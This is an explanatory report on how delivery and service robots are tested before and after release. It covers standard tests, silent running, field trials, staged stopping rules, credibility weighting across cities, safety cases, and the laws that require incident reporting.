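The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has led the development of more than 50 standard tests for "response robots", the remotely operated robots used by bomb squads and rescue teams. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* explains that each test isolates one ability and counts how often the robot can repeat a task. Operators can practise in advance, because the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody".

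The usual target is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Ten repetitions without a failure meet it, because a robot that fails one time in five would complete all ten only 11% of the time. Thirty repetitions with three failures also meet it. A bomb squad may accept 80% reliability, but a delivery robot that only just met the target would fail on one trip in five. The tests also measure the robot together with its operator, and for full assessments the developer supplies an expert operator.

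The main safety standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a second edition had reached its final draft by mid-2026 and was awaiting approval. The second edition covers hazards such as physical contact between robots and people. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for robots that take part in road traffic, so a delivery robot could meet that draft without anyone having checked how it crosses a street.

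Humanoid robots need a different standard because they fall over when their balance control fails. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, reports in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 and should take three years. The draft applies only to industrial environments, which ISO defines elsewhere as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid directing traffic.

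China is trying to fill such gaps. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan from August that includes methods for testing what the robots can do. In December the industry ministry listed nine mandatory standards and allowed 18 months to develop each, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. One would require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on and to carry a tamper-proof identifier (Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026)). The identifier would help people report incidents, but none of the nine standards is in force yet.

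### Running silently beside an operator

In silent running, a remote operator drives a delivery robot while the robot's software receives the same sensor data and computes the commands it would have given. A computer logs these commands without sending them to the wheels, and engineers compare them with the operator's.

Suppose the software and the operator disagree on 500 of 100,000 decisions. Reviewers watch the recordings and conclude that the software was wrong in 120 cases and the operator in 80, while in the other 300 the disagreement made no difference. The company can work on the software's 120 errors before the software controls any robots. But the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both made, such as failing to notice a white cane. To find those, the reviewers also have to watch recordings of a random sample of the decisions on which the software and the operator agreed.

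Silent running can't show how people would have responded to the software. If the operator passes a pedestrian on the right and the software would have gone left, nobody finds out whether the pedestrian would have stepped left too. Because the operator controls the robot, the software also never has to recover from its own mistakes.

### Taking the robot into the field

Next, developers watch the software drive the robot in the kind of place where it will work. Like on-road emissions tests, field tests lack most of the cues that reveal a laboratory test. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, describes how Kelo, a small company, field-tested a disinfection robot between June 2020 and April 2021. The robot has six ultraviolet lamps that can harm people, so it must switch the lamps off when it detects anyone nearby.

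Two or three times a week, Kelo's developers took their robot out without a formal plan and one of them tried to make it fail. They added the most useful failures to a set of planned endurance tests, in which the robot worked for long periods over a full week. The informal sessions turned up problems that the company's risk analysis could have missed.

The developers could not test every combination of distance, posture and obstacle, so they made a table of sensors and distances. They marked where a sensor would almost certainly detect a person, where it would almost certainly miss one, and where they were unsure. They then focused their tests on the uncertain distances and the boundaries around them. The delivery company could do the same for kerb heights, or for the distance at which its robot recognises a wheelchair.

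The planned person-detection tests all took place in one room, in natural light, with one person to detect. A robot could pass all of them and still fail to detect a second person at night.

Kelo's 16 incident reports were overwhelmingly about hardware, while its test reports mostly described software failures. Anyone who read only the incident reports would have worried about the wrong parts. Ortega and colleagues also had to leave out 238 log files that they could not link to a particular test. Kelo had built a tracking tool, but filling it in took too much time for such a small team. A delivery company with 100 robots would need to automate this record-keeping before release.

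### A stopping rule with numbers

The delivery robot now starts a supervised pilot. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes early pilots of self-driving vehicles as confined to narrow areas, often with a safety driver or remote human as a fallback. Reliability requirements are looser at this stage and tighten when paid service begins.

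A stopping rule sets in advance which results would allow the company to expand and which would make it stop. In this invented example, the city and the company define a harmful event as any contact that injures someone or knocks them over. In full service, they will tolerate at most one harmful event per 10,000 hours of operation. They accept weaker evidence at first, while there are only a few robots and people are close by to intervene.

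| Stage | Robots | Rate to rule out | Hours needed with no event | With one event | With two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant walks beside each robot | 5 | 1 in 500 hours | 1,500 | 2,370 | 3,150 |
| Remote supervision in two districts | 20 | 1 in 2,000 hours | 6,000 | 9,490 | 12,600 |
| Whole city | 100 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

The rule of three gives the hours each stage needs if no harmful event occurs. One event raises the 3 in the rule to 4.74, two raise it to 6.30, and a third ends the trial. If each robot works ten hours a day, every stage lasts 30 days with no harmful event, 47 days with one and 63 days with two.

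One event therefore adds 17 days to a stage, but the company should first stop all the robots until it knows the cause, because they all run the same software. If it then changes the software, the hours driven with the old version no longer count in full.

The extensions also weaken the test. A robot that averages one harmful event per 10,000 hours has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 hours without one. But if it can also pass after one or two events, its chance of passing rises to about 9%. A robot five times safer would pass about 89% of the time. The city can bring the 9% back down to 5% by requiring more hours at each step, as long as it sets those hours before the trial. If the company decides on extensions during the trial, nobody can calculate the risk of passing a bad robot.

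The city should also consider how many robots to add at once. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating for a limited period without a failure. Suppose the first stage has ruled out a rate higher than one harmful event per 500 hours. At that rate, five robots would have a 90% chance of getting through the next day without harming anyone, while 20 robots would have only a 67% chance. Adding a few robots each week would keep the daily risk lower while the evidence improves.

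Five robots in separate streets could run for years without revealing the problems that occur when robots meet. In September 2026, ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* reported that several Coco robots had blocked a pavement after an error made them all change route at once as they left their station. In Miami, an urban planning consultant saw two delivery robots blocking each other until one backed out (Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*).

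Coco's robots had one bus-shelter crash in more than a million miles. Even the last stage, a 30,000-hour trial, would probably not include an accident that rare. At about 5 miles per hour, the top speed of Coco's robots, the trial would cover about 150,000 miles and have at most a 14% chance of including one.

### Carrying evidence to a second city

After a good year, the company wants to expand to another city. Repeating all the stages would ignore everything it has learned, but skipping them would assume that the two cities are alike. Insurers have a compromise called credibility weighting:

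estimate = *Z* × local rate + (1 − *Z*) × prior rate,

where *Z* = local hours/(local hours + *K*).

The prior rate comes from another place, here the first city. *K* is the number of local hours at which the local and prior rates count equally. *K* is small if cities differ a lot and large if most of the variation within a city is chance. As local hours accumulate, *Z* rises from 0 towards 1 and the prior rate counts for less.

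Suppose that the robots had four collisions of any kind per 10,000 hours in the first city. In the second they have three in their first 2,000 hours, a rate of 15 per 10,000. If *K* is 8,000 hours, *Z* is 2,000/10,000, or 0.2, and the estimate is

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 collisions per 10,000 hours.

The second city needs a separate stopping rule that uses only its own events. If its limit is ten collisions per 10,000 hours, the robots appear to be well within it, even though three or more collisions in 2,000 hours would happen only about one time in 21 at the first city's rate. If the local rate stayed at 15, the estimate wouldn't pass ten until 9,600 hours, after about 14 collisions.

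*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. The total includes minor crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | *Z* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
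| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

The prior is the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. The weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix's own record counts for less than half of its estimate. Austin's rate falls from 10.15 to 6.12, which may hide a real difference. The city had 74 crashes, compared with 41 expected at the average rate, and that gap is far too large to be chance.

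However, Austin's mileage is an estimate. Jang divided Waymo's total mileage among the cities according to their shares of all miles driven up to the end of 2025. If service in Austin was growing faster than elsewhere, this method underestimates its mileage and overestimates its crash rate.

Jang also forecast rates for cities with no local data. The central forecasts were 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the lowest rate in the four cities. By the method's measure, Boston is very similar to San Francisco, which had a rate of 6.98. The formula for new cities appears to omit the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version behind about 99% of the crashes. Including it would raise Boston's forecast to about 7.2. An insurer or city that used the published forecast would have started with a prior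 much too low.

A prior can also mislead when robots spend their time differently in the new city. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models driving at junctions separately from driving between them, because the risk varies with the conditions. Suppose the delivery robot has one collision in 20,000 hours on open pavement and one in 2,000 hours at crossings. If it spends 5% of its time at crossings in the first city and 25% in the second, its collision rate will more than double, from 0.7 to 1.6 per 10,000 hours. The company can allow for this by calculating a rate for each condition and weighting it by the share of time robots spend in that condition in the new city, but it will have no rate for snow if the first city never had any.

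Prior confidence that a robot will be safe in a new place may do little to reduce the testing it needs there. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and assumes 80% confidence that it is even safer in city B. Showing with 95% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers in city B would still require significantly more testing. The remaining 20% allows for the car being less safe in city B, and good results in city A don't rule that out.

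### Testing again after an update

The company will keep changing the robot's software after release. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando recommends rechecking competence, timing and safety whenever a robot gets a new model, prompt, map or set of skills. The company could replay recorded incidents through the new version, rerun simulations like the Michigan driving tests, and repeat the silent running. The tests should cover behaviour the engineers didn't intend to change, like the behaviour that led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

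The company can then install the update on ten of its 100 robots and compare them with the other 90. In a week, those ten robots would work 700 hours. If harmful events happen once in 10,000 hours, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 7%, so the comparison provides almost no information about injuries. It is much more informative about frequent events. If robots normally brake hard once every ten hours, the ten should do so about 70 times, and a jump to 140 would be obvious. But a robot that fails to notice people will brake less often, so a fall in hard braking also needs investigation.

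### Arguing that the robot is safe

The company can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the robots cause no more than one harmful event per 10,000 hours in the approved districts. The company then needs evidence for each narrower claim that supports it, for example that the robot detects people in time, that its brakes work in the rain and that a remote operator answers within ten seconds.

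A reviewer can challenge a safety case by looking for facts that would make a claim false even if the evidence for it were true. For example, remote operators may have answered within ten seconds when there were five robots, but may take longer when 100 are stuck after a storm. The braking tests may have used new tyres. The company should have to answer each challenge with evidence or a narrower claim, such as one limited to dry weather.

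Reviewers should also check how the claims combine, because a case can be weak even when each claim in it looks solid. If a case depends on ten claims and the company is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is 60% if they are independent and could be as low as 50% if they aren't.

Ando warns that safety cases become outdated when robots are updated. He proposes making safety, security and control of updates separate requirements, so that skill at the task cannot make up for failing one. This would stop a company from offsetting a poor record at crossings with fast deliveries. Ando, who works for Panasonic, has not yet shown that his scheme predicts how robots perform in use. He suggests testing it by assessing robots at the start of a pilot, then counting later failures and human interventions.

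The company usually writes its own safety case and has a reason to leave out awkward evidence. An independent reviewer could find what is missing by checking the raw logs, but probably not by reading the finished document alone.

### What the law requires after release

Governments have written most of the legal duties for road vehicles.

| Rule | What it covers | Main duty after release | Status in December 2026 |
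|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Road vehicles with automated driving or some driver-assistance systems | Report crashes to NHTSA | In force, amended June 2025 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Vehicles authorised to drive themselves | Keep meeting safety requirements and give regulators information | Law since May 2024, full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping | Monitor incidents and report critical ones | In force since January 2021 |
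| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including many mobile robots | Correct or withdraw dangerous products and tell the authorities | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |

The American order has produced the most useful public data, including the crash reports behind the studies of Waymo. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report minor crashes that cause less than about $1,000 of damage, so a lower count after that month may not mean the cars are safer. The order also covers only crashes, so it did not cover the incidents in which Waymo's taxis passed school buses without hitting anyone.

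The British act is broader. It aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. It requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information, and creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Most of this is untested because the full scheme has not started.

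UN Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. These reports help regulators, but researchers can't use them unless someone publishes them. A broader UN regulation on automated driving adds requirements for a safety case and a system for reporting on vehicles in use.

The EU Machinery Regulation comes closest to covering the delivery robot, but it mostly concerns the design of machines before sale. Manufacturers must tell the authorities if they find that a product poses a risk, and keep a record of safety software versions for five years. A major change that creates a new hazard can require a new assessment. It doesn't create a public file of every collision like the American one.

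Crash-reporting rules for motor vehicles mostly don't cover robots that work on pavements, in shops or in care homes. US law defines a motor vehicle as one built mainly for public roads, which excludes pavement robots. Product or workplace safety laws may require a report when a robot seriously injures someone, but not when it knocks over a pedestrian without serious injury. A city can obtain some of these missing reports by making incident reporting a condition of a robot company's licence.

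Cities are still working out what data to ask for, according to Tu, although delivery-robot companies have been more willing to share it than companies like Waymo. Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, said the city's pilot was meant to evaluate performance and find areas for improvement (Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*). But after robots crashed into bus shelters, Coco and Serve both investigated themselves. Alderman Walter Burnett told CBS News that he would consider whether the companies were complying with safety protocols before taking a position, but he did not say how many incidents would be too many.

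### What the records leave out

Companies can collect near misses automatically by logging hard braking or passing distances, but a robot that doesn't detect a child won't log the near miss. Complaints from the public can fill part of the gap, though their number depends on how easy it is to complain. Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, rarely receives any. In Chicago, more than 4,600 people have signed a petition to pause the robots, and the form has a space for describing incidents (CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*). Some signers used it to raise privacy concerns, so the number of entries isn't a count of accidents.

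Interpreting a count of accidents also requires knowing how many hours or miles the robots operated. The American crash file doesn't record miles, so Jang had to estimate them from Waymo's announcements. If a fleet doubles in size and its collisions rise by half, the robots have become safer per hour, but someone who has only the collision reports would conclude that they had become more dangerous.

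Human help can make a robot's record look better than its software alone would. Ando gives the example of a system that has few collisions but depends on a trained engineer to keep restarting it. Suppose each of the 100 delivery robots needs three minutes of help every two hours. That would keep two and a half operators busy all day. If they prevent nine collisions for every one that happens, the published collision rate measures the robots and operators together. If the company then cut the number of operators, collisions could rise several times over with no change to the software. Companies should therefore report every takeover along with the operating hours.

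Pedestrians bear much of the risk while the company learns. In the invented trial, a robot only as safe as each stage's limit requires would cause an average of three harmful events in the hours needed for a clean pass. The company gains evidence and its customers get their food, but a pedestrian who is knocked over may not benefit from either. Pedestrians may also face privacy risks. Two lawsuits accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting people's facial and hand data through the robots' cameras, which both companies deny.

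Before a trial starts, a city can require insurance that pays injured people without a long dispute over fault. It can also keep the first stages away from schools and care homes, publish the rule for stopping the trial, and ask residents whether they want the robots. Alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed his Chicago ward, where most residents opposed the robots, and said the pilot would not expand there.
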